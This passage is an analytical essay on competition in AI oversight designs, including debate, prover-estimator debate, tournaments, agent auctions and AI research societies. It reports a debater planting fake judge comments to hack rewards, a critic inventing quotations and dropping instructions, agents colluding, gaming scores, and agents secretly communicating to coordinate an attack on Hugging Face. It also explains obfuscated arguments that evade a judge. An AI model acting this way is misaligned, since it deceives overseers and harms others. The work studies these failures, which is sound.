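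This is a serious objection to relying on competition, because successful competitors can keep new ones out, but it is a weaker objection to having rivals, since the fields improved when new rivals arrived. Joseph Priestley also held on to a theory for too long, but he had little power over anyone else by then, and chemistry lost only his time and that of a few others. Kitcher thinks it was "no bad thing" that they gave phlogiston every last chance. At the time, nobody could have known for certain that du Toit's stubbornness would turn out better than Priestley's.

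An overseer may be able to get the persistence of a rival programme without its power by guaranteeing assistants a budget of computing time. These assistants would have no students to place, no journals to edit and no say in what other assistants work on, and they could stop when the time ran out.

A mistake in the overseer's favourite approach is harder to correct, because each new assistant in iterated amplification will learn it from the overseer's answers, and the overseer need never be replaced by someone who favours a different approach.

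## Competition built into AI oversight and AI research systems

An assistant could benefit from proving the overseer's favourite answer wrong, even if nobody ever replaces the overseer. Several AI designs use this kind of competition, but they reward different things. Some spread effort across approaches without doing much to catch mistakes, and others do the reverse.

### Two models and a judge

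*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue with each other. Two agents receive a question and take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the structure of Kitcher's molecule. One argues that the X-ray photographs support a particular structure. The other replies that the argument depends on the distance between two spots, and that the first debater measured it incorrectly. They argue about the measurement until the judge only has to look at one photograph.

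Debate therefore breaks a question into parts, much as amplification does, so *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares it with factored cognition. But a debate follows only one branch of the tree of questions. If every question splits in two, the tenth level has 1,024 questions, and a debate reaches only one of them. The debater who hopes to find a mistake strongly influences which one.

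Debate could, in theory, settle questions that are much too hard for the judge alone. Irving and colleagues use an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can settle questions in the class NP, whose correct answers have short proofs. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that most mathematicians think is much larger. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) treats debate as a game in which one debater's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts an answer, and the other's is the probability that the judge rejects it. It describes debates in which arguing for the correct answer always gives a higher payoff, even for a debater with limited computing time.

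In the first experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. The debaters chose which pixels to reveal. This raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The test was mild because debaters who can only reveal pixels have little chance to flatter or confuse the judge.

Debate mainly provides error correction. It also offers limited hedging by considering two answers, but both may come from the same AI system. If that system would never propose building models of the molecule, neither debater will defend the structure that model-building would have found.

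### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe testing debate with people as the debaters and judges. They fixed several problems but were left with what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a 600-digit number is prime, and it is the product of two different primes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so the honest debater may know that there is a prime factor below 10³⁰⁰ without knowing what it is. The dishonest debater claims that there is no factor in the lower half of the range below 10³⁰⁰ and none in the upper half. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater has to guess which one to attack. If each guess has an even chance of being right, then after ten rounds of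 halving there is only about one chance in a thousand that the remaining range contains the factor, and that range is still far too big to search.

The honest debater could say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, sound argument. Amplification has a similar weakness. An overseer who asked separate assistants about 1,024 parts of the range might receive 1,024 confident answers, all but one of them correct. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and they warn in BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of their post, that this might be an important limit on both methods.

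The difficulty is one of unequal effort. As AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, explains, a dishonest debater can use a cheap strategy that forces an honest opponent to solve a much harder problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to remove this advantage by changing the second debater's job. A "prover" splits a claim into subclaims, and an "estimator" gives each subclaim a probability of being true, without having to say which one is false. The prover then disputes an estimate as too high or too low. Roughly, the prover's payoff from this is

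d × (t − p)

where p is the estimate, t is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false, and d is 1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high".

In the example, the estimator can give each half of the range a 0.5 probability of containing no factor. A prover who doesn't know where the factor is will gain or lose 0.5 by disputing either estimate, and will gain nothing on average. One step of the proof shows that the average gain in each round stays below a small fixed amount.

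The change lets a dishonest estimator make a sound argument look weak, though. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, all true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 0.99. The conclusion then seems to have only a 0.37 chance of being true, but the prover can gain just 0.01 by disputing any one step. The guarantee therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the estimates are slightly wrong. It isn't clear how many of the questions an overseer cares about have such arguments.

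### What judges do with the arguments

The newest experiments with human judges are moderately encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate true and false statements about unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic airliners. The share of human judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 per cent before reading a debate to 57.6 per cent afterwards. A single AI adviser arguing for one assigned answer did not help, as accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

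The judges in the debate group started out worse than guessing and ended up only somewhat better. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. That is still below the threshold of about 73 per cent above which a second plan for finding the molecule was more useful than rechecking the first, though these judges were ordinary people reading short debates on unfamiliar subjects. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant.

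Among AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this drop could be due to chance.

Judges also respond to how an argument sounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used detective stories with known culprits. They rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon or logical fallacies, or exploit first impressions. Among 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. No single technique had a significant effect.

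Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in unselected debates. But training a model to win debates would also reinforce whatever had worked on its judge.

A critic can help a judge even if it is free to agree with the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming or logic problems and defend its answers. A critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. Compared with letting the first model argue alone, adding the critic improved the judgements for three of five pairs of models but not for the other two. For those three, the improvement with the main prompts was 14 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

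The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs that didn't improve, judges tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and letting the models reply to each other made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

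Adding judges may not help much if they make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small language models was right 89.61 per cent of the time, and the best single judge 89.55 per cent. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two leading AI models, but only 0.41 between the errors of people and a model. A panel that includes people might catch more mistakes, although Shi and colleagues' methods for choosing between human and AI answers gained little from the lower correlation.

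### What models learn when winning pays

Most of these experiments used models not trained to debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), however, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to debate difficult mathematics problems. The model wrote solutions in the role of "Alice" and criticised them in the role of "Bob". A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of these votes that she won, and Bob's was the remaining share.

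In a comparison run without Bob, Alice only had to convince the judge. She soon learned to insert comments written as if by someone else, such as the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained them. Her rewards kept rising while her answers got worse.

With Bob, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same, and Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and then held steady. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without Bob and reached 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those two figures. The steadiness matters more than the two extra points, because someone training a model on questions without known answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and stop there.

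In early trials, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every exchange because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit his word count, and they think critics will normally exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. When the researchers made the judge weaker, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, though she used capital letters and accusations in her replies.

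The reward also overrode the researchers' instructions. They told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and at first he often did, but by the end of training he rarely conceded anything. In other runs they told Alice to give wrong answers, and she learned to ignore that instruction too. So a reward can overcome a bad instruction, but telling a model to be honest may not work for long if dishonesty is rewarded.

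This version of debate has error correction but no hedging. Bob criticizes Alice's solution without having to offer another one, so nobody needs to try a different method.

### Tournaments and markets for subtasks

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in 2025, generates many whole hypotheses in response to a scientific question and ranks them in a tournament. A model compares the hypotheses in pairs, sometimes by simulating a scientific debate, and the system gives each one an Elo rating, as used in chess. A hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76 per cent of comparisons between them. Other agents then revise and combine the leading hypotheses.

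The hypotheses compete here, but no agent gets richer when one wins. The tournament lets the system hedge, because it can keep several approaches going at once. It can also correct some errors, since comparing hypotheses may reveal a fault. But the judge is a model that assesses hypotheses before anyone has done the experiments, so an unusual but correct hypothesis could drop out early.

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) gave agents money to bid for the right to act. Each agent had a narrow role, such as planning or checking. At every step, the highest bidder acted and paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it. An agent that paid 3 and received 5 from the next agent made a profit of 2. Successful work also earned a reward from the task. The system removed agents that ran out of money and added new ones that were variations on rich or bankrupt agents.

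Every newcomer automatically bid slightly more than its rivals the first time it was eligible to act, so it got at least one turn even if no one had reason to expect much of it. An overseer could use a similar rule to give unpromising approaches a trial.

The main result, a rise in accuracy from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, comes from the best run. The average across runs was 43.9 per cent, which is worse than the 51.9 per cent for a single agent that used the same model and could do the whole task.

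The economy did better on financial research, averaging 52.5 per cent against 45.0 for a single agent. Removing the auction lowered the average to 48.0, and removing the new agents based on failed ones lowered it to 26.0. Trying new variations seems to have mattered much more than bidding, at least on this task.

The agents in that economy couldn't adjust their bids. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to bid for profit. Each agent buys an unfinished task, does some work on it and sells it to the next. Its profit is

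reward + price received − price paid

where the reward includes the cost of its own computing as a negative amount.

In a simulated news market, agents searched different collections of documents and another agent wrote the answer. The market succeeded 73.4 per cent of the time and a central controller using the same model 48.4 per cent. A controller with a stronger model reached 78.8 per cent but cost about ten times as much as the market. With a different method of learning to bid, the market's success rate was 40.0 per cent. On another question-answering test, the market was 85.0 per cent accurate and a controller with the same model 84.8 per cent, but the market cost about eight times as much in total.

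These markets need several bidders who are similar but not identical. If only one agent can do the next step, it can offer almost nothing for the unfinished work. The agents before it then can't cover their costs, and in Gemp and colleagues' simulation the whole chain collapsed. If the bidders are exact copies, they bid until none of them can profit, so they have no reason to take part. An overseer therefore couldn't create such a market simply by running more copies of the same model.

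In both systems, the agents compete to do individual steps in a task. An agent may lose money if its work is bad, because later agents will pay less for it, but only if they can recognise the problem. In these tests, the final reward also came from a reliable score, which an overseer with a new question doesn't have.

### Paying for reproductions

Human scientists get little credit for repeating someone else's experiment. In *MACC*, Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026) propose a system that would reward AI agents for doing so. Agents run by different organisations would analyse the same data and post their models, settings and results on a shared board. When one agent reproduced another's result, the system would reward both. The board would also help agents avoid repeating work by accident.

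This proposal could provide both hedging and error correction, because agents would submit rival models and check one another's results. However, Oyama and colleagues report no experiments with it.

The details of the reward would matter a lot. If agents were rewarded only for successful reproductions, they would rather repeat a result that has a 95 per cent chance of holding up than one with a 50 per cent chance, even though the community would learn more from testing the second. Both the original agent and the one reproducing its work would also benefit from a false report of success. Oyama and colleagues list this kind of collusion among the risks, along with agents submitting large numbers of invented results.

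### Allocating money without assigning work

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) argues that large populations of AI agents will organise themselves whether or not anyone plans it. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found a hidden way to communicate and coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Within days they had coordinators and separate teams. The paper concludes that designers should choose how agents are organised.

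They don't want a planner to do it, because a planner would have to know in advance which research questions will be productive. That knowledge is scattered among many researchers, and much of it doesn't exist until someone has tried the work. Wentworth had made a similar point about the information that prices provide.

Their alternative allocates resources without assigning work. A human "mayor" sets a topic and a computing budget, and chooses which laboratories hear about each call. Lead agents decide whether to submit a proposal, and those that decline write down why, which gives the mayor feedback on the topic. Three AI reviewers separately score each proposal's method, value and boldness. The best proposals win computing time, and each successful lead agent then directs a group of about a hundred others.

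Agents therefore compete for computing time by proposing whole research projects, and they receive it before they have results. A laboratory doesn't lose funding for a negative result, so it has one less reason to hide one. Some agents act as sceptics, who apply for funds to repeat or refute other agents' work and never exchange messages with the agents they are checking.

The system has run with about 10,000 agents, who submitted around 150 proposals. The mayor first asked for better ways to train language models. The laboratories converged on growing large models from smaller trained ones, and one of them measured a small gain. A laboratory with no stake in that result rebuilt the experiment and included the computing used to train the small model, an issue the first paper had left unsettled. It reported that growing the model gave the same quality for about 30 per cent less computing.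 Other laboratories tested the claim and did not all agree.

A planner who read the first laboratory's paper could have assigned the same follow-up, because the paper had already raised this cost as an open question. This weakens the suggestion by Asaria and colleagues that a planner would have had to know in advance that the cost was the problem. They are also reporting on their own system, without external review, and have not yet compared it with a planner or with unorganised agents. They cite an earlier experiment in which 16 agents with lead researchers, review and reputation produced better findings than independent agents with the same budget, but as they describe it, that experiment did not include a planner either.

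Asaria and colleagues' best evidence about rules comes from other researchers' simulated markets, in which AI agents colluded severely in 50 per cent of runs. Enforced rules reduced this to 5.6 per cent, while written instructions not to collude had no reliable effect. Asaria and colleagues also cite pricing agents that kept prices above the competitive level even though they could communicate only through prices. Keeping applicants and reviewers from exchanging messages may therefore not be enough to prevent collusion.

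Their own agents exposed a different gap in the rules. One looked at the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results.

| Design | What earns a reward | Who judges | What competitors put forward | What it mainly provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Convincing the judge | A person or a weaker model | An answer, then single claims within it | Error correction |
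| Hypothesis tournament | Nothing for the agents, but leading hypotheses survive | A model | Whole hypotheses | Hedging and some error correction |
| Agent economy and subtask auctions | Payment from the next agent and a reward for success | Later bidders and the task's score | Steps in a task | Some hedging over how to do each step |
| Shared board with reproduction rewards (proposal) | Good results and successful reproductions | Scoring rules | Whole models | Both, if the incentives work |
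| Competition for research grants | Computing time | AI reviewers and the mayor | Whole projects | Both, but not yet compared with a planner |

### Agents with something to win

The designers of amplification wanted assistants with no reason to mislead an overseer who couldn't check their answers, and several of these experiments support their caution. Bob didn't need any wider ambition to invent quotations, because they sometimes won him votes.

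Competitors also have reasons to conceal information. A debater gains nothing by pointing out the weakest step in its own argument. Gemp and colleagues expect the owners of agents in a market to protect those agents from being copied, so others may not learn about a method that works. Human scientists competing to make a discovery first have similar reasons to hold back results. An assistant in amplification can report a fault it notices in its own answer without losing anything.

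An economy that copies its richest agents could make matters worse by favouring agents that are good at getting money by any means. Asaria and colleagues warn that acquiring resources is useful for almost any goal. They try to avoid this problem by giving their agents the general purpose of advancing their field instead of a specific target. In one test, a group of agents couldn't find a mathematical proof it was asked for, said so, and reported what it could verify. That is a good sign, but it is only one case, and their lead agents still compete for computing time.

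Removing the competitors doesn't remove the problem, though. Alice cheated most when she had no opponent, and Anthropic's research agents found ways to game their scores without competing for a prize. Christiano and colleagues expected that amplification would often reward assistants for the overseer's approval, and in those cases adding a critic may make it safer. The objection is much stronger when rewards are added to a system whose assistants only imitate.

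How long the stakes last also matters. A debater's reward depends on one verdict, and two debaters whose rewards add up to 1 can't both gain by colluding in that debate. By contrast, an agent in an economy keeps its money for the next task, and a lead researcher keeps its reputation. So debate comes closer to the short-sighted assistant that Hubinger wanted. Still, a model might carry habits it learned from winning debates into other work, and Kenton and colleagues have yet to study how the training affects deception more generally.

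Designers can also enforce rules that make cheating harder, like the rules against collusion in the simulated markets. Such rules also have drawbacks. For example, the word limit that stopped Bob from winning by making longer arguments also left him less room to explain a subtle mistake.

The simplest way to avoid these problems would be to use a critic that isn't rewarded for winning. Elasky and colleagues got most of debate's benefit from a single critique by a model that was free to agree and was not trained to win. That may be all an overseer needs to check a finished answer. But when Kenton and colleagues tried fixed critics during Alice's training, the results were no better than with no critic. These preliminary trials suggest that a critic has to keep learning while the assistant does. In their experiments, Bob learned from the reward for beating Alice.
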